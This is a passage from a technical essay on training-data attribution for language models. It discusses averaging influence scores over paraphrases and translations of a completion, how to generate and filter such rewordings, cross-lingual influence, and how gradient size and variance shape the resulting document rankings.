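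This is a serious problem if the completion is on the list. The model has just generated it, so it will usually be far more probable than rewordings by someone else. The log-sum then gives it nearly all the weight, which makes the result nearly the same as the exact-string measurement. If we remove the completion from the list, most of the weight goes to whichever rewording is closest to the model's usual phrasing, so the measurement still depends mostly on one string. Of the three, only the mean remains an average over many wordings no matter how much their probabilities differ.

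The maximum can be the right choice for other purposes. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) uses it in ParaEval, a method for scoring multiple-choice tests. The usual method picks the answer option the model gives the highest log-probability, as worded in the test. ParaEval takes up to six wordings of each option, including the original, and gives the option the score of its most probable wording.

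One of their test items, on electric charge, shows the effect. A model with 3 billion parameters gave both the correct option, "charge of -3", and the wrong option, "charge of +3", a log-probability of −9.3 after rounding, and it picked the wrong one. Rewording the correct option as "negative three charge" raised its log-probability to −6.5, while the best version of the wrong option, "charge of plus three", reached only −8.6. With ParaEval, the model got the item right.

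Suppose we use only the two wordings of the correct option to trace which documents led the model to this answer. The maximum would trace only "negative three charge". The log-sum would give that wording about 94 percent of the weight, and the mean would give it 50 percent. A document that led the model to write "charge of -3" would therefore get no credit under the maximum, a little under the log-sum, and an equal share under the mean.

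Janeiro and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know whether a model has learned a fact in any form. They argue that an average would measure whether the model is robust to all phrasings. To compare the three combinations directly, they trained English models on a set of documents and Spanish models on machine translations of the same documents, so a fair test should give both about the same score. The table shows the English models' lead in percentage points on ARC, a set of school science questions. They tested the smallest models on the easy version and the others on the hard one.

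| Model size | Original wording only | Maximum | Log-sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 4.84 |
| 3 billion | 1.88 | 0.51 | 1.37 | 5.97 |
| 8 billion | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 4.10 |

On ARC, the mean made the gap larger than it was with a single wording. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a short text, the mean narrowed the gap from 0.82 to 0.22 points for the smallest models. One possible reason for the poor result on ARC is length. Janeiro and colleagues asked their paraphraser to vary length from a key noun to a long explicit sentence, and a long variant has a very low total log-probability, which lowers the mean.

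I don't think this is a strong objection to using the mean in attribution. A multiple-choice test compares levels of log-probability, so a rewording whose log-probability is 20 units lower can make an option lose. An influence score, however, depends only on how the log-probability changes.

An influence score drops any constant difference like that, and only the response to training remains.

### Crediting wordings the model would never produce

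Under the mean, a document's score is how much the log-probability of a rewording from $Q$ would change, on average, if the document had slightly more weight in training. This score does not measure whether the model would still have expressed the content. The log-sum comes closer to measuring that. If the list contained every wording of the content, the sum would be the probability that the model expresses it, and a document that only moved probability from one wording to another would score zero.

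The mean doesn't have this property. Suppose training moves 0.001 of probability from the likely wording to the unlikely one in the two-wording example. The sum stays the same, so the model is no more likely to produce one of the two wordings than before. But the log-probability of the likely wording falls by 0.11 and that of the unlikely one rises by 11.5, so the mean rises by 5.7. It is fair to object that the mean credits documents for wordings the model would almost never produce.

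With equal weights, an awkward rewording may even contribute more to the averaged gradient than a natural one, because it contains many improbable tokens.

The rewordings are probes to test whether a document helps with all of them, so the model does not need to produce them. With 20 rewordings, a document that raises the log-probability of one odd rewording by 0.20 and has no effect on the others scores 0.01, while a document that raises the log-probability of the name by 0.05 in every rewording scores 0.05.

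This works only if the unlikely rewordings depend on the same knowledge as the completion, which they sometimes don't. "George Washington was the first US president" reverses the order of the completion, and Grosse and colleagues' word-order result suggests that training on a document can teach the model one order without the other. The mean would then raise a document's score for an association that played no part in the completion. So a high averaged score is evidence that a document helps the model express the content in various ways, which is a weaker claim than that the document explains why the model produced this completion.

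By the gradient formula above, the log-sum over every wording has the same query gradient as the mean if the rewordings come from the model's own distribution over texts with that content. Anyone who accepts the objection can therefore keep the mean and get the rewordings by sampling many completions from the model and keeping those with the same content. This is practical only when the content appears often enough in the samples.

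The log-sum seems the better measurement for a short answer, where one can list nearly all the likely wordings. For a paragraph, a few dozen rewordings cover almost none of the probability, so the log-sum no longer approximates the log of the total probability across wordings. It mostly reflects the most probable rewording in the list, which makes the mean easier to defend for paragraphs.

### Earlier uses of the same kind of average

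The averaging itself is not new. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, averaged log-probabilities over several prompts to find out which facts a model knows. They kept the answer fixed and reworded the question, which is the reverse of rewording the completion after a fixed prompt. For an answer $y$, a subject $x$ and prompts $t_1$ to $t_K$, their score is

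$$s(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log P(y \mid x, t_i)$$

The smaller version of BERT, an early language model, got 31.1 percent of the facts right with a single handwritten prompt for each kind of fact. Choosing the best single prompt from the handwritten one and its paraphrases raised this to 34.1 percent, and averaging over the top five prompts raised it to 36.6 percent. Jiang and colleagues preferred averaging log-probabilities to averaging probabilities, and suggest that it works better because it penalises an answer that is very unlikely under even one prompt.

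Jiang and colleagues averaged over different things than ParaEval did, although the two results look opposite. They scored the same one-token answer under every prompt, so length couldn't affect the comparison, while the strings scored in ParaEval had different lengths.

Jiang and colleagues also tried unequal weights, which they trained to maximize the probability of the correct answers. This raised accuracy further, but the weights tended to concentrate on one prompt. For questions about religion, "x who converted to y" got 0.615 of the total weight. Weights like these would be a poor choice for attribution, because the measurement would again depend mostly on the one wording that works best with the model.

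Attribution methods have long allowed targets that combine many queries. Besides the sum that Wei and colleagues allow, *Concept Influence* gives the loss summed over a whole test set as one possible target. It also points out that a sycophantic response can take many forms, so a single example may not capture the behaviour. To address this, it measures a direction in the model's internal activations rather than averaging over the forms. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* analyses a model's average accuracy over several queries and proves a result that holds for any positive weights on them. Those queries can be entirely different questions, whereas rewordings must all express the same content.

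Short searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no attribution study whose target is the log-probability averaged over rewordings of a completion. The searches did not cover blogs or forums, so such a study may exist.

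## Producing rewordings and translations that keep the content

The averaged measurement keeps whatever all the rewordings have in common, so someone has to decide what that should be before a paraphraser writes anything. The instruction "keep the meaning" is too vague.

### What has to stay the same

Suppose someone wants to read a partner's email, and the model replies "I'm sorry, but I can't help you get into someone else's account." We could require a rewording of this reply to make the same claim, so that each text implies the other (mutual entailment). We could require it to perform the same speech act, in this case refusing. Or we could require it to have the same tone. Five invented candidate rewordings show how much these standards differ.

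| Candidate | Mutual entailment | Same speech act | Same tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't help you log in to another person's account." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I can't help you get into an account that isn't yours." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "No. Ask the owner." | No | Yes | No |
| "I'm sorry, but getting you into someone else's account is beyond my abilities." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't discuss that." | No | Yes | Yes |

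The fourth candidate passes for entailment only if "can't" means "am unable to". As a reply, it reports a limitation and doesn't refuse anything.

The choice of what a rewording must preserve can change which document ranks first. Suppose a collection of customer-service apologies raises the log-probability of any apology by 0.06, and an article on account theft raises the log-probability of a refusal by 0.04, however it is worded. If every rewording must keep the apologetic tone, the apologies average 0.06 and rank first. If rewordings only have to refuse, and one in three also apologises, the apologies average 0.02 and rank second. Both rankings are correct, but the first ranks documents by their influence on apologetic refusals, and the second by their influence on refusals in general.

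Whether a rewording keeps the content can depend on which behavior someone is tracing. "Ibuprofen will ease the pain" implies "ibuprofen may ease the pain", but not the reverse, so a test for mutual entailment rejects the pair. A test for the same speech act would accept the pair, since both sentences give advice. Someone tracing where a model learned to recommend ibuprofen could accept both sentences, while someone tracing where it learned to hedge needs the hedge in every rewording.

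In mathematics, strict entailment is useless as a test of whether a rewording keeps the content. A theorem is true in every possible case, so any theorem implies any other, and a proof about prime numbers would count as a rewording of a proof about triangles. A better standard is that the steps stay the same, though their order can also matter. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes $a = 2m$ and $b = 2n$, and concludes that $a + b = 2(m+n)$. Swapping the first two steps changes very little, but putting the conclusion first changes what the model has to predict, because the result now comes before the algebra.

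The word-order experiment by Grosse and colleagues showed that order matters for facts too. In a version with an invented president, Zorald Pfaff, rewordings of a training sentence kept its influence as long as they preserved the meaning and put the name last. Deleting the office from a reversed sentence did not change its influence, so any influence it had came from the name alone. For a factual completion, it therefore makes sense to keep the order fixed or to score reversed rewordings separately.

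A pun may have no rewordings. "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest" and "I used to be a banker, but I stopped caring about the work" imply each other, but the second isn't a joke. The double meaning more or less survives in French and Spanish, where one word covers both kinds of interest. German has a different word for each, so a German translation has to drop the joke.

The wording of a direct quotation is its content, so the exact-string measurement is the right one. Grosse and colleagues tested six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, and the top-ranked training sequences always contained the passage itself. If the quotation is part of a longer answer, the paraphraser can keep it verbatim and reword the surrounding text.

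### Prompting a language model

The easiest method is to ask a language model for rewordings. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on how often this works. Its framework, AUGMENT, rewords the questions auditors ask a model to see whether the model's answers change. AUGMENT was not built for attribution, but the paraphrasing problem is the same.

A separate instruction covered each of five kinds of change: prepositions, synonyms, active or passive voice, formal style and African American English. Each instruction included an example and rules, such as changing nothing else, returning the sentence untouched if no good change existed, and leaving bracketed words alone. Brackets would also keep a name or quotation unchanged. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 then returned up to five versions of each text, in order of preference. Annotators judged whether 4,452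 of these versions followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural.

About nine out of ten formal-style versions were valid, but only about a third of the changes of voice were. The synonym versions that failed mostly sounded unnatural or shifted the meaning. In one, a family that needed a new roommate "needed a novel lodger", and their interested friends became fascinated mates. Both models are now dated, so a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

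A plain request for "different paraphrases" avoids the long instructions but seems to produce a narrower range of rewordings. When Chataigner and colleagues sorted the results of such a request by type, most were formal rewrites or synonym swaps, and very few changed a preposition. Their sorting rules are often wrong, so these proportions are rough. Any tendencies common to all of the paraphrasing model's versions are a separate source of bias.

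Five versions in a single reply are not independent draws from the rewording distribution $Q$, because the model conditions each version on the earlier ones. Independent draws need separate requests with some randomness in the sampling. A list from a single reply can still serve as a fixed set of test wordings, but the usual standard error for independent samples doesn't apply to it.

### Controlled generation, grammar rules and round trips

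Controlled paraphrase generation specifies what the rewording should look like. LingConv, the system that Elgaar and Amiri (2024), in *Multi-Attribute Linguistic Tuning for Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, describe, takes an English sentence and target values for 40 properties, including sentence length, word frequency and number of clauses. It works in a loop:

1. A model writes a first version.
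2. A second model estimates the properties of that version and how far they are from the targets.
3. The program makes a small change to the numerical representation of the input sentence, in the direction that should reduce the gap, and generates again.
4. It keeps the new version only if the gap has shrunk and a classifier still puts the probability of equivalent meaning above a threshold.
5. It stops when no further change passes both tests.

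Some combinations of targets are impossible for a given sentence, so the system uses the nearest one it can reach. Its control over length is useful for attribution because rewordings of similar length avoid the weighting problem that comes with total log-probabilities. One could also spread the rewordings evenly over short and long words or simple and complex grammar. However, Elgaar and Amiri trained the system on pairs of short English texts, including duplicate questions from Quora, so it may do badly on a paragraph of advice.

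Grammatical transformations, like the passives and clefts that Liu and Penn used, are the most predictable. They keep almost every content word and mainly break up runs of neighbouring words, so a document that matches the completion on a few rare words would keep most of its credit. Many sentences also can't be transformed in the desired way, such as "The first President was George Washington", which has no passive. Where a passive exists, it can be awkward. One of Chataigner and colleagues' annotators accepted "The board meeting could not be started by us at 9am today", but another rejected it as unnatural.

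Round-trip translation rewords a text by translating it into another language and back. It takes little work, and the choice of words doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used it to reword a 62-statement political questionnaire, translating each version into German and back with DeepL.

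| Language | Statements that came back unchanged | Median word overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 0.63 |
| Spanish | 5 | 0.57 |
| French | 3 | 0.68 |

So about one English statement in seven came back from round-trip translation word for word, and the typical statement kept well over half its words. This fits a more general criticism in *SMCLM* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and Poświata, 2025) that methods that don't learn from paraphrase pairs, including round-trip translation, often produce text too close to the original.

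Closeness doesn't guarantee the same meaning either. Across five models, answers to the original and reworded English statements correlated at 0.92, but four of the models moved to the right on the economic scale. The round trip may have changed what some statements claimed, or the models may be sensitive to harmless changes of wording. Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions and don't attribute the difference to wording alone. An influence score would have the same ambiguity, so a meaning check has to come before the scoring.

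### Human writing

A person can understand the purpose of a reply, and can try to preserve a pun or keep a refusal polite without being told to. People are probably the best choice for the hard cases above and for writing the first few examples that a language model then imitates. Writing by hand takes longer per rewording than any automatic method, and people also have favourite phrasings.

People also disagree about what counts as a good rewording. In the AUGMENT study, two annotators judged each candidate, and a third broke ties. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give), was 0.76 and 0.92 for the two models' preposition changes, but only 0.23 and 0.16 for their synonym changes. Most disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural. Two of the three annotators were not native English speakers, which may have lowered the agreement, but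 a single reviewer's decisions on synonyms would still be a weak standard.

### Filters for meaning

An entailment filter uses a classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. It has to run in both directions, because checking only whether the completion implies the rewording lets through candidates that leave something out, and checking only the reverse lets through candidates that add a claim or drop a hedge. Even then, it will miss a lost joke or a change of tone.

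Embedding similarity gives a score rather than a yes or no, so it needs a cutoff. It is likely to be weak on pairs like "The Borcut is a tributary of the Colnici" and "The Colnici is a tributary of the Borcut", which contain exactly the same words but contradict each other. A two-way entailment check should catch that contradiction, but simple counts of shared words cannot.

AUGMENT applies three checks to each candidate. Its embedding similarity to the original must be above 0.75, and it must pass a test for the requested kind of change, such as a program that detects passives. It must also sound natural, as measured by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model. In most cases, the candidate's perplexity must be less than 2.5 times the original's. Chataigner and colleagues also tried two other similarity measures, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but changing their cutoffs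 made little difference. Perełkiewicz and colleagues likewise consider both unreliable for judging paraphrases.

The next table compares the share of all candidates that annotators judged valid with the filter's precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that were valid, and recall is the share of valid candidates that the filter accepted.

| Kind of change | Valid, GPT-4o | Valid, DeepSeek | Filter precision | Filter recall |
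|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 82% | 65% | 89% | 91% |
| Synonyms | 77% | 62% | 67% | 91% |
| Voice | 33% | 39% | 43% | 72% |
| Formal style | 92% | 89% | 93% | 90% |
| African American English | 72% | 76% | 83% | 76% |

Accepting every candidate would have given a precision somewhere between the two "valid" columns. Compared with that, the filter clearly helped with prepositions and helped somewhat with dialect, but it did very little for synonyms and formal style. More than half of the changes of voice it accepted were still bad. Chataigner and colleagues tuned the cutoffs against these same annotations, so the filter may do worse on new text.

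The filter accepted some bad rewordings and rejected some good ones. It accepted "the family for young kids" in place of "the family with young kids", but rejected a version in which a heated argument became a dispute that "was turning quite fiery", because its perplexity was too high. The perplexity check also did the most harm to dialect rewordings, possibly because the model used to compute perplexity was biased against African American English. More generally, a perplexity check is more likely to accept wordings to which its language model assigns high probability.

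If no candidate passes, AUGMENT keeps the original sentence. That is sensible for an audit, where there must be a question to ask, but in attribution it would put the exact string back into the average. An attribution study should leave that paraphrase's place empty and generate more candidates.

### Diversity, and the pull towards near-copies

A set of rewordings can lack diversity because each one is close to the completion or because they are close to one another, and these need separate measurements. The share of words in common can measure closeness to the completion. Self-BLEU is the usual measure of closeness within the set. BLEU, developed to score machine translation, counts how many short runs of words in one text also occur in another. Self-BLEU scores each rewording against the rest of the set and takes the average, so a lower value means more variety. BLEU compares only wording,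 so it suits this purpose even though it is a poor test of meaning.

Five rewordings can all be very different from the completion and still be nearly identical to each other, for instance if every one begins "It was George Washington who". A high self-BLEU would reveal this similarity even when overlap with the original is low.

Rewordings that barely change the original defeat the purpose of averaging. In the presidents example, changing "United States" to "US" gives "The first President of the US was George Washington". This keeps all six words that the French document shares with the original completion, so the document's score is still 0.13.

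Unfortunately, a perfect copy also passes every meaning filter. It implies the original and follows from it, its embedding similarity is 1, and its perplexity is the same. The stricter the filter, the more it favours candidates like this. Filtering replaces $Q$ with a new distribution, in which each rewording's probability depends on its chance of passing:

$$Q'(r) = \frac{Q(r)\,\Pr(\text{pass} \mid r)}{\sum_{s} Q(s)\,\Pr(\text{pass} \mid s)}$$

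Suppose 30 percent of a paraphraser's output is near-copies, and a filter passes 95 percent of these and 40 percent of the freer rewordings. Near-copies then make up half of the filtered set. If a stricter filter passes 90 percent of the near-copies and 10 percent of the freer rewordings, near-copies make up 79 percent.

Changing more of the text doesn't always make a rewording less likely to be valid. In the AUGMENT study, GPT-4o's formal rewrites altered about 23 percent of the text and its preposition changes about 7 percent, yet the formal rewrites were valid more often. It is therefore worth looking for kinds of change that models do well before loosening the filter. The other remedy is to limit word overlap as well as check meaning, so that the filter rejects candidates that are too close to the original wording as well as those that differ too much in meaning. The number of rewordings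 needed then depends on how the averaging works.

### Translations

Translation is an attractive kind of rewording because it changes nearly all the words at once, but it raises the question of whether to translate the prompt too. The definition of the paraphrase-averaged measurement keeps the original prompt $x$. Since a model rarely answers an English question in Korean, much of the query gradient for a Korean translation would come from the switch of language. A document such as a phrasebook could then score well by training the model to continue English text in Korean. Grosse and colleagues found something similar with a prompt that asked for a Mandarin translation of an English passage. The top 100 training sequences mostly had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Putting the Mandarin first in one of them reduced its influence from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020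 for the Mandarin text alone.

Translating both parts avoids the switch. The measurement for language $\ell$ becomes

$$f_\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim Q_\ell}\big[\log p(r \mid x_\ell; \theta)\big]$$

where $x_\ell$ is the translated prompt and $Q_\ell$ the distribution of translated completions. This is no longer the same measurement, because the model is now answering a different prompt, and its answer may be different too. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models consistently answered questions better in their original language than in English translation, and Llama and Mistral models mostly did, with Arabic as the exception. Before using a translation, one should let the model answer the translated prompt freely and check that it still says roughly the same thing.

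Translators also change the content. Before looking at any of the models' answers, Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked the official Spanish version of their questionnaire for changes in meaning and flagged 10 of the 62 statements. The equivalent for attribution is to settle the list of translations before computing any influence scores, so that nobody drops a translation because of the documents that score highly with it.

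Translation preserves some of the wording. "George Washington" is the same in Spanish as in English, and "president" becomes "presidente". A document that only mentions Washington therefore keeps its advantage in Spanish, but loses some of it in a language with another script if the translator transcribes the name. Because translations usually have more tokens, pooling them with the English rewordings would give the translations extra weight. Reporting a separate ranking for each language avoids this.

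Translating into languages the model handles poorly causes a different problem. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) found that models are less factual in languages with fewer speakers and less training text. If the model can't recall the fact in such a language, the documents that raise the log-probability most may be those that improve its general ability in the language. Recall also depends on the fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo-7B, a mainly English model, through its training and found that it recalled frequent facts more accurately across languages. It also recalled some rare facts correctly, which suggests transfer from other languages.

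### Influence across languages

Translations help only if a document in one language can influence a completion in another. Grosse and colleagues gave the first evidence for large models in 2023. They took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown dialogue and for a simple question about water, translated both prompts and completions into Korean and Turkish by hand, and recomputed the influence of the same English sequences. The influence was close to zero for the 810-million-parameter model and rose gradually with model size, up to 52 billion parameters.

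The experiment had only two queries, and the sequences came from the top of the English ranking. These sequences would probably score lower on any second query, even another English one, so the results don't show how much of the drop is due to language. They also don't show which documents would have ranked first for the Korean version.

Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, on 2,000 examples in each of five languages, then used TracIn to find the 100 most influential training examples for each test item. In two of the tasks, the training data had the same content in every language, so they could check whether the influential examples from other languages were translations of the influential ones from the test item's own language.

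Many of the influential examples from other languages were translations of test-language examples that were also in the top 100. The share was 58 to 62 percent for judging whether one sentence implies another. For recognising paraphrases, it was 43 to 46 percent in four of the languages and 31 percent in Korean. Chance would give at most 5 percent, since the top 100 can include no more than 100 of the 2,000 examples in the test language. An example's content therefore had a large effect on its influence, whatever the language. Korean drew least on the other languages, and only about 11 percent of the influential Korean examples were entirely in Korean script. Choenni and colleagues suspect that the mixture of scripts explains some of the remaining links, which would be the same problem as names that translation leaves unchanged.

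When Choenni and colleagues left Korean out of the fine-tuning data and repeated the test on Korean items, only 5 percent of the top examples were translations of the Korean examples that had ranked highly before. The figure for Spanish was 14 percent. Influential documents in one language are therefore poor predictors of which documents would have influenced the model without them. These results are for classification after fine-tuning, and the researchers expect that models may share less across languages when they generate text.

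*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) blended a model's internal representations of the same fact in two languages and found that the model still gave the right answer, with only the output language changing. This suggests that the languages share a representation of the fact, one that lies close to English. If so, a document that teaches the fact in English should also raise the log-probability of a Spanish statement of it. But the study didn't compute influence scores, and some models' processing was more English-centred than others'.

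### One completion from start to finish

Suppose the prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen for a sprained ankle?" and the model answers "Ibuprofen may ease the pain, but check with your doctor first if you take blood thinners." An investigator wants to know which training documents led the model to give this advice, including its caution. Each rewording must therefore entail the completion, be entailed by it, and express the same degree of certainty, though its tone may vary. No rewording may share more than 70 percent of its words with the completion.

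The candidates below are invented, and the overlap is the share of each candidate's words that also occur in the completion.

| Candidate | Method | Overlap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For the pain, ibuprofen might help, though anyone on blood thinners should ask a doctor beforehand." | Prompted model | 38% | Keep |
| "Ibuprofen will ease the pain, but check with your doctor first if you take blood thinners." | Prompted model | 94% | Reject: loses the hedge |
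| "Ibuprofen may relieve the pain, but check with your doctor first if you take blood thinners." | Prompted model | 94% | Reject: near-copy |
| "Ibuprofen might help with the pain. Ask your doctor before taking it." | Prompted model | 50% | Reject: loses the condition |
| "The pain may be eased by ibuprofen, but your doctor should be consulted first if blood thinners are taken." | Grammar rule | 58% | Reject: unnatural |
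| "Ibuprofen can relieve the pain, but consult your doctor beforehand if you are taking blood-thinning medication." | Round trip | 50% | Keep after an edit |
| "If you take blood thinners, talk to your doctor before trying ibuprofen, which could reduce the pain." | Human | 59% | Keep in a separate group |

The second candidate only changes "may" to "will", so an embedding filter would very likely accept it. An entailment check would reject it because "may" doesn't imply "will". The fourth tells everyone to ask a doctor, which implies the original advice but doesn't follow from it. Two reviewers disagree about whether "can relieve" in the round-trip version is a stronger claim than "may ease", so they change "can" to "might". The last candidate puts the warning first and may draw on a different association, so it gets its own score.

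The three remaining rewordings have 16 or 17 words each, so length barely affects their weights. All contain "ibuprofen", "pain" and "doctor", so a document that merely mentions the drug will still get some credit. The investigator would also repeat the procedure to get more rewordings, because three are too few to average.

For a Spanish set, the prompt becomes "¿Puedo tomar ibuprofeno para un esguince de tobillo?" and one candidate is "El ibuprofeno puede aliviar el dolor, pero consulte antes a su médico si toma anticoagulantes." The dispute over "can" and "may" disappears because "puede" covers both, but the translator had to choose between the formal and the informal "you", and the everyday "blood thinners" became the medical term "anticoagulantes". The investigator also samples the model's own answers to the Spanish prompt. If these never mention anticoagulants, the Spanish set would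 measure advice that the model doesn't give in Spanish, so it is better to leave the set out.

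## Why averaging weakens influence tied to phrasing

Three rewordings of the ibuprofen advice were too few to average. The number needed depends on how similar a document's effects are across rewordings.

### How much each extra rewording helps

A training document can raise the log-probability of a rewording by teaching the content that all the rewordings share, or by teaching the particular words of that one. We can write its score on rewording $k$ as a shared term plus a specific term:

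$$\mathcal{I}_k(z) = c(z) + e_k(z)$$

Influence scores are linear in the measurement function, so the averaged score is the shared term $c(z)$ plus the mean of the phrasing-specific terms. Averaging leaves $c(z)$ unchanged and shrinks only the phrasing-specific contribution.

Now pick a document at random from the training set. Assume that its specific term has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ on every rewording, and that its specific terms on any two rewordings have correlation $\rho$. This correlation is positive if a document that matches the phrasing of one rewording tends to match the others too, which happens when the paraphraser has habits. The variance of the mean adds up $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances:

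$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e_k\Big) = \frac{1}{K^2}\Big[K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big] = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)$$

Adding rewordings shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. The table uses an invented value, $\rho = 0.3$, because nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for influence scores. The last column also assumes that the shared term has variance $\sigma^2/4$ across documents and is uncorrelated with the specific terms.

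| Rewordings ($K$) | Variance from phrasing, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ | Standard deviation, as a multiple of $\sigma$ | Share of score variance due to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.440 | 0.66 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.370 | 0.61 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.335 | 0.58 | 43% |
| No limit | 0.300 | 0.55 | 45% |

The first five rewordings provide 80 percent of the variance reduction that averaging can achieve here, while going from ten to twenty lowers the variance by only 0.035. Making the rewordings more varied can help more than adding more of them. With $\rho = 0.1$, five rewordings bring the variance down to 0.28, which is lower than any number of rewordings can reach with $\rho = 0.3$.

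The model is a simplification. A document that teaches the name "George Washington" will help some rewordings more than others, since the name is easier to predict in some of them, and the specific terms include these differences. The variance also describes the whole training set, whereas an investigator usually reads only the top ten documents. Most documents share no distinctive phrasing with a given rewording and a few share a lot, so the top of a ranking over millions of documents depends on those few.

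### A ranking that reverses twice

The scores below are invented. Document A has the same sentence pattern as the completion but states a different fact, and document B states the completion's fact in other words. The list of wordings includes the original completion.

| Document | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
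| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| A, with a closer match | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

On the original wording alone, A beats B by 10 to 3. Averaging over five wordings puts B first, by 3.4 to 2.0. But if A matched the original more closely and scored 20 on it, A's average would rise to 4.0 and A would be first again. Averaging divides the effect of A's phrasing by five but doesn't remove it.

If B kept averaging 3.4 on further rewordings and A kept scoring zero, B would have the higher average again after a sixth wording. If A scored 100 on the original, that would take 30 wordings in total.

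Leaving out the original, as the definition recommends, gives A a mean of 0 and B a mean of 3.5. This fixes the ranking here, but another document could share a long run of words with rewording 2, score 20 on it and 0 on the others, and still rank above B with a mean of 5. Each added rewording brings its own accidental matches, so a larger $K$ reduces the weight of each match but increases their number.

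### Rewordings with large gradients

Even when every rewording has the same weight in the average, those with longer gradients affect the ranking more. Suppose five query gradients are at right angles to one another, four of length 1 and one of length 6. The squared length of their sum is 40, and the long gradient contributes 36 of that, or 90 percent. Ranking documents by the average would then be close to ranking them by that one rewording.

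A rewording can have a large gradient just because it has many tokens, since the gradient of the total log-probability is the sum of the tokens' gradients. The norm of this sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens if their gradients point in unrelated directions, and in proportion to the number of tokens if they all point the same way. Other things being equal, a 40-token rewording would have a gradient two to four times as large as that of a 10-token one.

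Improbable tokens have a similar effect. If the next token in the text has probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$. Backpropagation carries this derivative to the model's parameters, so the parameter gradient tends to be much larger for an improbable token.

Here are invented probabilities for one of the rewordings from the presidents example, again treating each word as one token:

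| Token | Probability | $1 - p$ |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| US | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| presidency | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| began | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| with | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| George | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Washington | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 4.08, with 72 percent coming from "US", "presidency" and "began" and about 1.5 percent from the name. Most of the signal therefore comes from places where the paraphrase differs from the wording the model would most likely produce. A document full of sentences like "The Roman Empire began with Augustus" could score well on this rewording just by making "began" more likely. Other rewordings differ from the model's wording in other places, so averaging reduces this effect as long as the differences aren't all of the same kind.

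### Scaling the gradients or taking the median

The per-token mean is one remedy for unequal gradients, and it is still a single measurement function. It corrects for most of the difference in length but not for improbable tokens, and it gives less credit for a name in a long rewording.

Another is to scale each rewording's gradient $g_k$ to length 1 before averaging. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, scale both the query gradient and the training gradient in this way, because a large gradient could otherwise dominate the score and hide how well the directions agree. Scaling the query gradients alone gives

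$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k \rVert}$$

This gives the rewordings unequal weights, with rewording $k$ weighted by $1/(K\lVert g_k \rVert)$. If we fix those weights at their values in the trained model, the result corresponds to one measurement function for that model. A different model, or an earlier checkpoint of the same one, would give different weights, so its scores would come from a slightly different measurement function.

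Ordinary gradient length may also be the wrong measure for influence functions. It includes directions that the inverse Hessian later shrinks, so a rewording whose gradient has length 1 could still dominate the average. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* avoids this problem for training gradients by measuring the length of each gradient $g$ as $\sqrt{g^\top B g}$, where $B$ is the approximate inverse Hessian. The same formula would work for rewordings.

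Neither kind of scaling changes the relative contributions within a rewording, so the name in the table above would still supply about 1.5 percent of the signal.

The median of the scores is much less sensitive to one extreme value than the mean. Document A's median is 0 even with the closer match, while B's is 3. However, the median score isn't the influence on any single measurement function. For a fixed measurement, the estimated effect of giving two documents more weight is the sum of their scores, but medians don't add this way. Suppose one document scores 10, 0 and 0 on three rewordings and another scores 0, 10 and 0. Each has a median of 0, but their combined scores are 10, 10 and 0, which have a median of 10.

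The median of the log-probabilities defines a measurement function, but its gradient is the gradient of whichever rewording has the median value, so the ranking again depends on a single string.

| Method | Corrects for length | Corrects for improbable tokens | Ignores one extreme score | One measurement function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | No | No | No | Yes |
| Per-token mean | Mostly | No | No | Yes |
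| Unit-length gradients | Between rewordings | Between rewordings | No | Yes, for a fixed model |
| Median of scores | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

The median is probably more useful as a check than as the main score. If a document has a high mean but a median near zero, its rank comes from only a few wordings.

### How similar the gradients of paraphrases are

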